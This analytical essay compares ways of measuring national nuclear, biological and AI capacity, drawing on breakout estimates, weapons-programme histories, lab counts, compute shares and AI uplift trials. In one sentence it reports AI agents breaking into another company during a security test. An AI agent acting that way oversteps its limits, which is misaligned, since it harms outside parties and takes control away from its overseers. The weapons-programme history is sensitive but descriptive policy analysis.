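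The figure of ten bombs still describes how much material Iran had, but no one can responsibly say how long making a bomb would take. Holdren wrote in May 2026 that Iran's timeline was "impossible to say". Based on the few public statements by US officials, he thinks Iran may be able to recover a useful amount of the 60 per cent stock within a month and may have hundreds of working centrifuges.

Analysts can still give conditional estimates. Holdren calculates that if Iran could reach a quarter of its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and 1 per cent of its centrifuges, it could make about 70 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent in four and a half months, which is more than two significant quantities. If it could reach neither, it would first have to dig out or rebuild its equipment, and the formula does not include the time that would take. Goldston adds that a hidden group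 of centrifuges is credible because the IAEA has been unable to monitor Iran's centrifuge manufacturing since February 2021. He has no direct evidence of such a group, but if one exists, the old estimates would be relevant again.

### How long real programmes took

NTI's *Nuclear 101* points out that breakout time matters only once a government has decided to seek a weapon, and governments are unlikely to plan around it. Breakout estimates also leave out the political obstacles that Sagan describes.

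Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), measured how long countries took to get a nuclear weapon, counting from a government's decision to pursue one until its first successful test, or until it had working weapons if it did not test. He found 17 programmes. The seven that began before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded: South Africa after five years, Pakistan after 18 and North Korea after 29. Iran's was unresolved when he wrote, and the other six governments gave up.

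Most specialists had expected nuclear weapons to become easier to build. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty making bombs. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, veterans of the American nuclear establishment, wrote in 2009 that a determined and well-industrialised country could make one in less than three years. Hymans objects that technical progress should have made later programmes faster, but plainly didn't. Most of the later countries also had relevant experience, having run a research reactor for years before they started.

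Hymans argues that political interference hinders nuclear weapons projects. Scientists on these projects need resources, control over their own work and a belief in what they are doing. Governments with strong, rule-bound institutions tend to allow these conditions. Where power is personal, leaders damage the work by meddling, appointing favourites and threatening people. In Iraq, Hymans argues, political control became suffocating after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took charge of the programme in 1987. China succeeded under Mao partly because General Nie Rongzhen shielded its scientists from the Communist Party.

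Three political scientists reviewed the book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013). All admired it, but two had serious doubts about its explanation. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union ran the second-fastest programme in history under the kind of personal rule that Hymans considers harmful. He also thought Hymans had dismissed leaders' urgency too quickly. The United States ran the fastest programme while fighting the largest war in history.

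Gaurav Kampani challenged Hymans's argument using Hymans's own evidence on Iraq. Saddam Hussein mostly left his nuclear scientists alone between 1981 and 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blamed the chief scientist's controlling habits, a shortage of skilled workers and weak industry. He also asked why the same dictatorship had managed to produce ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones, a difference that political interference alone can't explain.

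Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies and do not determine results. He argued that China had a rule-bound faction around President Liu Shaoqi as well as Mao's faction, and that the bomb programme did best when Liu's side was stronger. This may be good history, but it makes the theory harder to test, because when a personal dictatorship succeeds, a historian can usually find some well-run part of it to credit. Hymans also accepted Kampani's summary that personal rule is a necessary but insufficient condition for failure. South Korea does not fit that summary, because it abandoned its programme in the 1970s under heavy American pressure but is not on Fuhrmann's list of countries in the dataset that leaned towards personal rule.

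South Korea's case also suggests a problem with the sample, because a low success rate may reflect outside pressure as much as incompetence. Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, and Iraq's programme ended with the 1991 Gulf War. Some programmes may also appear long because leaders paused them. Hymans counts Iran's programme as continuous from 1985, but the IAEA and Western governments say that its organised weapons programme ended in 2003.

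The average of 17 years is weaker still, because it comes from only three countries, whose times range from five to 29 years. It also depends on which dates are used. Pakistan finishes in 1990 in these data, eight years before its first test, and North Korea finishes in 2009 because Hymans regards its 2006 test as a failure. He admits that the data are "hardly unimpeachable", but says that other lists of weapons programmes show the same trend. The slowdown is probably real, since every programme before 1970 succeeded and most later ones did not, but its size is much less certain.

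This is consistent with the short breakout times, which leave out the time needed to build the plants that produce fissile material. Of the 17 countries, only India had ready access to separated fissile material when it began, and the others had to build the plants first. Iran spent decades on that stage, so it would be a mistake to expect another 17 years of delay if its material and enough centrifuges survived. But a country with access to fissile material may still take years to test a device. India had access to plutonium in 1964 and did not test one until 1974.

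The historical average is an even poorer guide to Japan, which has tonnes of separated plutonium, advanced industry and strong institutions. No country with all three has started a weapons programme since 1970. If Hymans is right about management, Japan would probably do much better than the average. Michael Chase, the third reviewer, concluded the same about both Japan and South Korea, and Hymans agreed.

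## Measuring biological capacity

Analysts can measure nuclear weapons programmes by the fissile material they all need, but biological weapons programmes have no such bottleneck. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University explains why in her reply to reviews of her book on these programmes (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). The microbes, buildings, equipment and much of the production process also have legitimate uses in research and medicine. Specialists have tried several times to define where civilian work becomes weapons work, but in her view none of them succeeded. Iraq exploited this overlap in the early 1990s, when it told United Nations inspectors that Al Hakam, its main site for producing biological agents, was an animal feed plant.

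Quantity is a poor guide to danger as well. The IAEA can set 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a threshold for concern, but nobody can set a comparable threshold for microbes. One laboratory worker infected with a contagious microbe could start a pandemic. Microbes also die or change in storage, so a large stock may be less useful than its size suggests. A Soviet defector said that his country had made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax bacteria. Yet there is so little evidence of how the Soviet military meant to use such weapons that Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), question whether it had a battlefield doctrine for them.

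The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty banning these weapons, sets no threshold either. It bans microbes and toxins if their kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Jacques Hymans, one of the book's reviewers, calls this "almost a post-modern parody" of a definition, because it depends on whether the owner's lawyers can think of another reason for having the material. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) defends the wording, arguing that a definition based on purpose will not go out of date when the technology changes. Both are right, but such a definition gives analysts no quantity to measure.

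### What the available measures record

Analysts therefore count things related to a possible weapon. These counts can help assess a country's offensive ability, its exposure to accidents, or its defence against outbreaks, but people often treat a figure suited to one of these as a measure of all three.

| Measure | What it records | Offensive ability | Accident exposure | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
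| **Maximum-containment laboratories** | Buildings at biosafety level 4, sometimes including planned ones | Poor guide | Partial: where an accident could happen, but not how much work goes on or how carefully | Partial: research on the most dangerous diseases |
| **Publications and workforce** | Open research and trained people | Partial: the scientific base, but not secret work | Helps to locate laboratories | Partial: research skill, but not public health services |
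| **Biomanufacturing** | Plants and what they can produce | Partial: possible scale, but not whether a weapon would work | Poor guide | Good for the supply of vaccines and drugs |
| **Global Health Security Index** | Preparedness for epidemics | Not designed for this | Partial: rules on laboratory safety and security | The broadest measure, though a weak predictor |

The best-known laboratory count comes from Global BioLabs, a mapping project at King's College London and George Mason University. The Japan Times (2023) says the project's 2023 report found 69 level 4 laboratories that were operating, under construction or planned, compared with about 25 a decade earlier. Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* (2023) gives 51 for the same report, apparently because it leaves out laboratories that had not yet opened. If the older figure of 25 also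 covers only working laboratories, the number roughly doubled over the decade rather than nearly tripling. The headline figure of "more than 100" also includes laboratories that work at level 3 with extra precautions.

The number of level 4 laboratories in a country is a very poor measure of its offensive ability. Sweden and Switzerland have level 4 laboratories and no biological weapons, while Iraq built its weapons without such a laboratory. The count is more useful for judging the risk of accidents. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) found that about three-quarters of the operating laboratories were in cities, where an escaped microbe would have more people to infect. It also found that most new construction was in Asia, where India alone had announced four laboratories.

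Counting laboratories doesn't show how well they are run, so the project also scores countries on how they manage biological risks. In King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023), Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the report, said that many of the Asian countries building these laboratories scored poorly. Across all the countries, rules to prevent accidents were stronger than rules to prevent theft and misuse, and oversight of dual-use research was weakest. Lentzos also argues that risk rises with the number of laboratories and people handling dangerous microbes. That is probably true if standards stay the same, but a badly run laboratory can add more risk than several good ones.

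Level 3 laboratories are far more common, and nobody has a complete list of them. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, located them by searching for scientific papers based on work done in them. This method misses secret programmes, so a country that publishes freely would look more capable than one that does the same work and hides it. Missing data probably lowered North Korea's score on the nuclear indexes in much the same way.

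Counting biologists has a similar weakness. Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries that have had organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, and most had fewer than 100 staff. A group that small would not show up in the national statistics of any country with a pharmaceutical industry. Even an accurate headcount can mislead, because biologists cannot easily switch specialties, and a virologist may be little use to a team that needs a biochemist.

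Biomanufacturing is the hardest of these to measure because there is no agreed international figure for it. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the number of biological research and development facilities is growing worldwide but does not say how much the manufacturing plants could make. An analyst could add up a country's annual vaccine output or the volume of its production vessels. The total would show how much the country could make of something it already knew how to make, which is useful to know about vaccines in a pandemic, but not whether anyone there could turn a microbe into a weapon.

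The Global Health Security (GHS) Index is the most ambitious measure. It scores 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and on their health systems, commitment to international rules and political risks. In 2021 the average score was 38.9 out of 100, almost the same as in 2019, according to the GHS Index's *Global preparedness*. The average for prevention, which includes preventing the release of dangerous microbes, was only 28.4.

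The United States had the top score in the 2019 GHS Index but then handled COVID-19 badly, as Devex's *2021 GHS Index finds world dangerously unprepared for future pandemics* points out. It had excellent laboratories and plenty of scientists, but the index could not predict how well the country's leaders would use them, or whether the public would follow their advice. The index's scores are better for finding gaps, such as a country with no national plan for testing, than for forecasting which countries will do well.

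An Africa-only version published in 2026 uses the scores more in this way. It assessed 54 countries on 190 questions, and 52 had improved by at least one point, according to NTI. But its researchers finished collecting data in January 2026, and a country can lose trained staff much faster than anyone can update an index. The GHS Index warns that the scores may not fully reflect recent cuts in American and European aid.

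### One laboratory, three kinds of capacity

The US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, shows why these measures are hard to separate. It adds to American defence by developing vaccines and treatments for some of the most dangerous diseases, but it also adds to accident exposure. In 2019 federal regulators made it stop work on dangerous microbes, partly because of problems decontaminating its waste water.

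The most serious American case of suspected misuse also involved the institute. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the institute. If so, he used skills he had learned by working on an anthrax vaccine. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and the National Research Council later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

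A new laboratory of this kind would improve a country's defence score but also increase its exposure to accidents. It would also train people who could help develop a weapon if a government asked them to. Analysts cannot weigh these effects without knowing what experiments the laboratory runs, how it supervises them, and what its staff have learned to do.

### Skill that is not in the instructions

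Staff knowledge is the hardest of these to observe because so much of it is tacit. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie of the University of Edinburgh. They define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and send, and tacit knowledge as what nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can.

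MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to nuclear weapons. They used the historical record and weapons designers' recollections to argue that design depends on judgement learned on the job. If all the designers stopped work without training successors, that judgement would die with them. A later generation would still have the physics and the documents, but would have to rediscover much of the rest by trial and error. In this limited sense, they argued, the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

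The United States had a smaller version of this problem in the early 2000s, when it needed to make more of a foam material for its Trident missile warheads. The government had made the material before and owned the records, but many of the people who knew how to make it had retired, and the attempt to reproduce it ran into delays and rising costs.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that skill matters even more in biology, because living organisms vary and react to small differences in handling. She describes two kinds of tacit knowledge. People can put the first kind into words, but only after working together long enough to notice what they were leaving out. The second is too complex or unconscious to explain, and newcomers can learn it only through long collaboration.

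One of her examples is a controversial bird flu experiment that *Science* published in 2012, after months of argument over whether terrorists could copy it. The eight-page article drew on ten years of preparation and four years of research by a large team. It could not convey all that experience, so someone who had only read it would be far from able to repeat the work.

This kind of skill belongs to a team in a particular place, and it can disappear when the team moves. American and Soviet managers suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved weapons work between sites. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also lost skills when it moved its biological work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments feared that hostile states would hire its weapons scientists. Vogel notes in *Analyzing Knowledge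 Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* that there was little understanding of how their knowledge might spread. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a state that hired one of these scientists would get only part of what the old team knew.

Analysts cannot count tacit knowledge, but they can ask how long a team has worked together, how many of its experienced members have left, and whether it has already made something similar, such as a difficult vaccine. Answering these questions requires inside information about each institution, so the answers are unlikely to produce a simple national score.

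### The Soviet Union and Iraq

The Soviet programme was by far the largest in history. Cross and Carus write that it employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades. Much of its later work took place inside Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1974, two years after it signed the BWC. Biopreparat looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and did make real medical products. Estimates of its staff run from about 30,000 to 40,000. It had five main institutes for weapons research, as well as production plants that could switch to making weapons in wartime. The Soviet military ran other laboratories, including the one in Sverdlovsk that released anthrax in 1979.

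Secrecy misled foreign governments. Cross and Carus say that US intelligence grossly underestimated the programme near the end of the Cold War, so even an effort this large can escape outside measurement. But secrecy also hurt the programme. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge inside a programme, because scientists cannot freely compare results or ask each other for help.

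By her account, the Soviet Union got surprisingly little for its money. It started 20 years before the United States, yet by the 1960s the two had achieved about the same. In its last two decades the programme expanded enormously but failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered microbes. She blames the way the state ran it. Facilities were far apart and did not share what they learned. The KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in each one, and scientists under pressure to follow procedure sometimes faked results. Where the programme did make progress, some directors and politicians had protected their teams from these conditions and built on skills the country already had.

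Iraq's programme was much smaller and shorter. A first attempt began in the mid-1970s and collapsed amid fraud. The government tried again in 1985 and continued until the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq could afford to buy equipment and supplies abroad. It also started with a reasonable number of trained scientists, but then pushed many of them out in favour of loyal members of the ruling Ba'ath Party. Those who stayed worked in fear of violent punishment, and the interruptions gave teams little chance to build experience.

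Whether Iraq failed depends on what counts as a weapon. In 1995 it admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley still says that it did not produce a working weapon, because she counts only weapons that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and Iraq had not got that far. That is a sensible military standard, but it would have been little use to a neighbouring country deciding whether to hand out gas masks in 1991.

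Hymans has a more general objection to her standard. He thinks her cases imply that it is easier to make a weapon that kills large numbers of people indiscriminately than a battlefield weapon, which has to hit a target, work predictably and spare friendly troops. He points out that the Sverdlovsk release might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. She replies that the release was an accident with an agent still under development, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. She is right about the definition, but Hymans's point matters more for global catastrophic risk, because a programme can fail by its own military's standards and still be able to cause a disaster.

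He also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its management was as bad as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. He suggests that its size and fragmentation helped, because scientists could avoid Moscow's scrutiny, whereas Iraq's scientists could not avoid Saddam Hussein's. She rejects this explanation, saying that political officers were present throughout the Soviet system and that Stalin's purges had removed many good biologists. She adds that South Africa's programme was almost free of political control, and that its director, Wouter Basson, used that freedom to enrich himself.

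The Soviet Union's greater success than Iraq's cannot show how much management matters, because the Soviet Union also had more money, more people and many more years. Better evidence comes from within the Soviet programme, where a huge increase in resources after the early 1970s brought disappointing results. The American programme supports the same conclusion. It lasted almost three decades and built a complete system for research, production and testing, but never gave the military a weapon that suited its needs. Organisation and accumulated skill explain why extra money bought so little in the Soviet Union and the United States. These cases do not show whether the work would be hard for a well-run programme, because there has not been one to study.

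### Whether machines and contractors can replace the skill

Most of this evidence comes from programmes that had ended by the mid-1990s. Since then, companies have begun to sell made-to-order DNA and run experiments for customers they never meet. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that these "cloud labs" could let people outsource some of the work they lack the skill to do themselves. Most, but not all, screen their orders for signs of malicious use. CNAS also reports that more pessimistic experts point to published experiments in which scientists built powerful viruses from materials anyone can buy.

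Two more recent results support part of this argument. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 30,000 experiments in making proteins. Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran the experiments, and the work cut the production cost by 40 per cent. Human staff mostly prepared materials and looked after the machines.

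Skilled people used to do much of that designing and repetition by hand. But both teams were already experts with excellent equipment, so the results show that experts can now do more with fewer people. It is much less clear that beginners can do the same work, and a randomised trial of novices using AI models from mid-2025 found no significant gain in completing a full series of laboratory tasks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, in a podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarises, that new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve.

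That has often been true, but her historical evidence for it is weaker than it looks. She cites the Soviet failure to make weapons from genetically engineered microbes. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer of her book, objects that the whole Soviet complex was too dysfunctional to be a good test of what genetic engineering can do. Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews, suggests the better approach of asking what skills each new tool still requires and how often it goes wrong. The answers may differ between tools and may change within a year or two.

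Cross and Carus doubt that scientific advances will set off a biological arms race. They count at most ten state programmes active at once, in the late 1970s, and fewer today, even though the science has advanced enormously. They think governments have stayed away mainly because the weapons have little military use. The small number of programmes is good evidence of what governments want but much weaker evidence of what they could do, since a government with no interest in a weapon doesn't find out how hard it would be to make.

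Using contractors also makes secrecy harder for a government, because a foreign company would have a record of each order and might report it. A state could avoid this by building its own automated laboratories, but it would then need people who can run and repair them. For now, automation probably helps most in countries that already have a strong scientific base. If contractors take over more of the skilled work, a count of a country's own laboratories and scientists will understate its capacity, and analysts will also need to know which companies the country can buy from and which orders those companies refuse.

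## Measuring AI capacity

Compute is the input to advanced AI that most closely resembles fissile material. Chips are physical objects that companies sell in large numbers and install in big buildings, so analysts can count them far more easily than microbes. But a country also needs electricity, researchers and working models, and its rank depends heavily on which of these factors an analyst measures.

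The table compares the United States and China. Most of its figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a university institute. The compute shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) and from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

| Measure | United States | China | Others |
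|---|---|---|---|
| **AI supercomputer performance, by location, March 2025** | About 75% | About 15% | European Union, about 5% |
| **AI compute, by where the chips ended up, since 2022** | 72% | About 10% | About 18% in total |
| **Data centres of all kinds, 2025** | 5,427 | 449 | Germany, 529; United Kingdom, 523 |
| **Notable AI models, 2025** | 50 | 30 | South Korea, 5 |
| **AI patents granted, 2024** | 12% | 74% | Europe, 3% |
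| **AI authors and inventors, 2025** | 220,520 | Not covered | India, 50,460; Germany, 48,520 |

### Chips and data centres

Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, lists of supercomputers and other public sources for AI systems. They included any system on a single campus that, when it opened, had at least 1 per cent of the leading system's performance, then added up their theoretical peak performance in each country.

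The researchers estimate that they found only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, including about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's. Because the sample is so small, one newly discovered supercomputer could shift the national shares. China's share seems to have reached 40 per cent in early 2022 and then fallen, but they cannot tell whether this happened. They still think the current shares are about right, because they checked them against other data. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data as a lower bound because China discloses so little.

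The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. Analysts often convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many calculations per second. By this measure, the American systems in the sample had nearly eight times the compute of the Chinese ones. In 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI training, they had just under five times as much. The H100-equivalent figure uses the least precise format each chip supports, down to 8-bit, so it favours a country whose chips handle 8-bit arithmetic well.

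Epoch AI's newer estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records and Chinese production data, so it depends much less on company announcements. The two methods give almost the same American share, so a figure of roughly three-quarters is fairly credible.

China's share is less certain, mainly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers evading American export controls had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of it most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

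The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then allowed for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, but accept that the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. Second, they multiplied the number of Chinese resellers by the volume each probably handled.

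A count of data centres is a much worse guide to compute. It puts China fourth, behind Germany and the United Kingdom, because it leaves out how big each centre is and which chips it has. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, but a count would give the two sites equal weight.

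### Electricity, researchers and models

Electricity limits how many chips a country can run. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, nearly enough for New York state at peak demand. It multiplied the rated power of the chips that companies had sold by about 2.5 to allow for cooling and other equipment. The estimate therefore cannot serve as an independent check on chip sales.

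Electricity supply could soon matter more. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends up to 2025 continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will need about 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which would be a large advantage if it could get enough chips.

Measuring compute by electricity use currently overstates China's capacity. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while xAI's original Colossus had about 670 in March 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11 per cent, measured in gigawatts. If Horinger is typical, China's share of actual computing power is probably lower. However, the ownership data behind the 11 per cent figure leave out smuggled chips, which understates China's share.

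The figures for researchers come from Zeki, a data company that identifies people from the papers, datasets and models they produce. The figures do not cover China, so they cannot show whether the United States or China has more AI talent. They are more useful for tracking changes elsewhere. For example, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

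Epoch AI's list of notable models includes Chinese models, but choosing what to list takes judgement. Epoch AI chooses models that set new performance records, are widely cited or have historical importance. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so a joint project can count for more than one country. OpenAI alone had 19 models on the 2025 list. A company that releases a new version every few weeks can add more to its country's total than one that releases a single better model.

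### Making advanced chips

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all the leading ones, including those that Nvidia and AMD design in the United States. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips to move data quickly. Its main producers are the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. The United States may have three-quarters of the world's AI compute, but if it lost access to Taiwan, it could not quickly replace the chips made there. TSMC's newer American operation began work only in 2025.

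China is trying to build more of this supply chain at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output has less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's.

Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's chip output. Huawei has used foreign parts that it stockpiled or smuggled, and its leading 2025 chip contained processor parts from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to a teardown. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as China produced, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Export controls also keep its manufacturing partner, SMIC, from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines.

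Analysts should record a country's stock of chips separately from its ability to make more, as they should with fissile material. A country cut off from imports could keep using its existing chips for years, but it would fall behind if it could not replace them.

### How rankings combine the parts

A composite ranking turns all these measures into one score. Its designers choose the indicators, rescale each to a common range such as 0 to 100, give each a weight and add up the results. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool does this with dozens of indicators and lets users set their own weights.

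Two of Stanford HAI's indicators, notable models and patents, are enough to show how much the weights matter. In this example, the country that leads on an indicator gets 100 points for it, and the other country gets points in proportion.

| Method | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **National totals, equal weights** | 58 | 80 |
| **National totals, 70% of the weight on models** | 75 | 72 |
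| **Per person, equal weights** | 84 | 57 |

If models and patents are weighted equally, China ranks well ahead of the United States because it has six times as many patents. The United States leads once models get a little more than two-thirds of the weight. It also leads with equal weights if both indicators are measured per person, since China has about four times as many people.

A per-person figure can show how important AI is within a society, but it is a poor measure of what a country could build. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips, whatever the country's population. The United States has the most AI authors and inventors in Stanford HAI's data but ranks eighth per person, with Switzerland and Singapore at the top. Luxembourg ranks second for patents per person with about 80 patents.

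Adding the indicators together also lets a high score on a less important indicator make up for the lack of something essential. A country with many patents could score well even if it had too few chips to train a leading model. The same fault put Trinidad ahead of North Korea on the nuclear indexes.

### Why economic strength is not a measure of danger

These rankings mostly measure commercial and scientific success, much of which has little to do with any catastrophe. Denmark has more AI authors and inventors per person than the United States, but its AI patents are concentrated in energy, including wind power. Large companies use much of their compute to choose advertisements and recommend videos.

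Commercial success is a poor guide to how capable a country's models are. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The best Chinese models lag much less in performance.

Danger also depends on what a model can do, who has access to it and how well its developer controls it. A small group could misuse a model it did not build. Even a wealthy developer can lose control of its own systems, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when its AI agents broke into another company during a security test. A ranking based on investment and patents would not capture either risk. Large-scale compute is more relevant, because a country without it cannot train the most capable models, but it does not indicate how a country intends to use them.

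### Whose capacity it is

National totals also only partly measure the AI capacity that belongs to each country, because a few companies own most of the world's compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The American share of compute by location is very close to that, but the two figures do not cover exactly the same chips, since these companies also have data centres abroad.

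The companies that own the chips are often not the ones training the leading models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI also thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. To put even half the national total into one project, the US government would have to break thousands of contracts and shut down services people use every day. It might do this in a war, so the total is best understood as latent capacity. China's total has the same limitation, because Epoch AI's category for Chinese owners covers companies based in China and does not imply state ownership.

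Data centres abroad make it even harder to say which country has the capacity. Suppose a Singaporean company runs a data centre in Malaysia with American-designed chips and rents it to a developer in Beijing. Malaysia could shut down the data centre, and the United States could block further chip sales to the company, but the Chinese developer would end up with the trained model. American export rules generally allow such rentals, and estimates of chips smuggled into China do not include the rented chips.

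The compute that a country's developers use is therefore the best guide to what they could train, but public data mostly record where compute is located or who owns it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot know how China uses compute without something like a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

Open-weight models are the hardest to assign to a country because anyone can download them. Once released, a model adds to the capacity of every country with enough chips to run it, including those that could not have trained it, and the developer cannot take it back. The country where it was developed keeps an advantage in making the next one.

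In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged behind the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the lag at four to eight months. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

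These figures depend on which models and tests the analysts choose, and they go out of date quickly. Developers can train a model to do well on popular tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Companies may also have better models they have not released. The gap in a particular skill, including one that matters for weapons, can be much larger than the gap in general scores. The estimates are good evidence that the leaders' AI capabilities do not stay exclusive for long, but they do not show when a specific dangerous ability will become available to everyone.

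### What AI adds to biological and nuclear capacity

AI could also increase a country's nuclear and biological capacity. The best direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners in biology is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet.

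The main outcome was whether people completed the core series of tasks. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (four people) did, compared with 6.6 per cent (five people) in the other group. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent, although that could be due to chance.

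Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from moderately less likely to more than twice as likely. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, as one would expect from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work on tacit knowledge. The trial is weak evidence about later models or trained scientists.

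Developers' own reports on newer models are more worrying. In its June 2026 system card (a report on abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and there seems to be no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models to check its judgement against.

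If Anthropic is right, the warning applies to governments more than to beginners. A national programme has laboratories, equipment and experienced staff who can judge whether a model's advice makes sense. AI, like laboratory automation, would then most help programmes that already have a strong scientific base. It might help less where the main obstacles are secrecy and political interference, as they were in the Soviet Union and Iraq.

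The need for fissile material limits what AI can add to a country's nuclear capacity. A model might help engineers design equipment, run simulations or find faults in a plant, but it cannot reduce the separative work needed to enrich uranium, and a country without centrifuges would still have to build them. AI is likely to matter most for a country that already has enrichment or reprocessing plants but lacks some of the specialists for the remaining work. Even then, a weapon design would be hard to check without real experiments. Breakout time would change little unless AI helped the country build better centrifuges or more of them, but the work that follows might go faster.

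### Measuring how well a country could cope

A country that ranks low on every measure of AI capability may still suffer badly if someone uses AI against it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this vulnerability by adapting methods that governments already use to judge how well a society would withstand a disaster. It applies them to AI-assisted cyberattacks and to chemical and biological attacks.

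The framework has three parts. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, such as heavy reliance on digital services or poor public health. Coping capacity is what a country could use immediately after an attack, including emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security specialists and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

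Some familiar indicators have a different meaning in this framework. People and equipment that could help make a biological weapon count as capacity in an assessment of what a country could do, but here they are a vulnerability because terrorists might use them. Similarly, a country with a highly connected digital economy tends to do well in AI rankings, but it also gives attackers more to disrupt.

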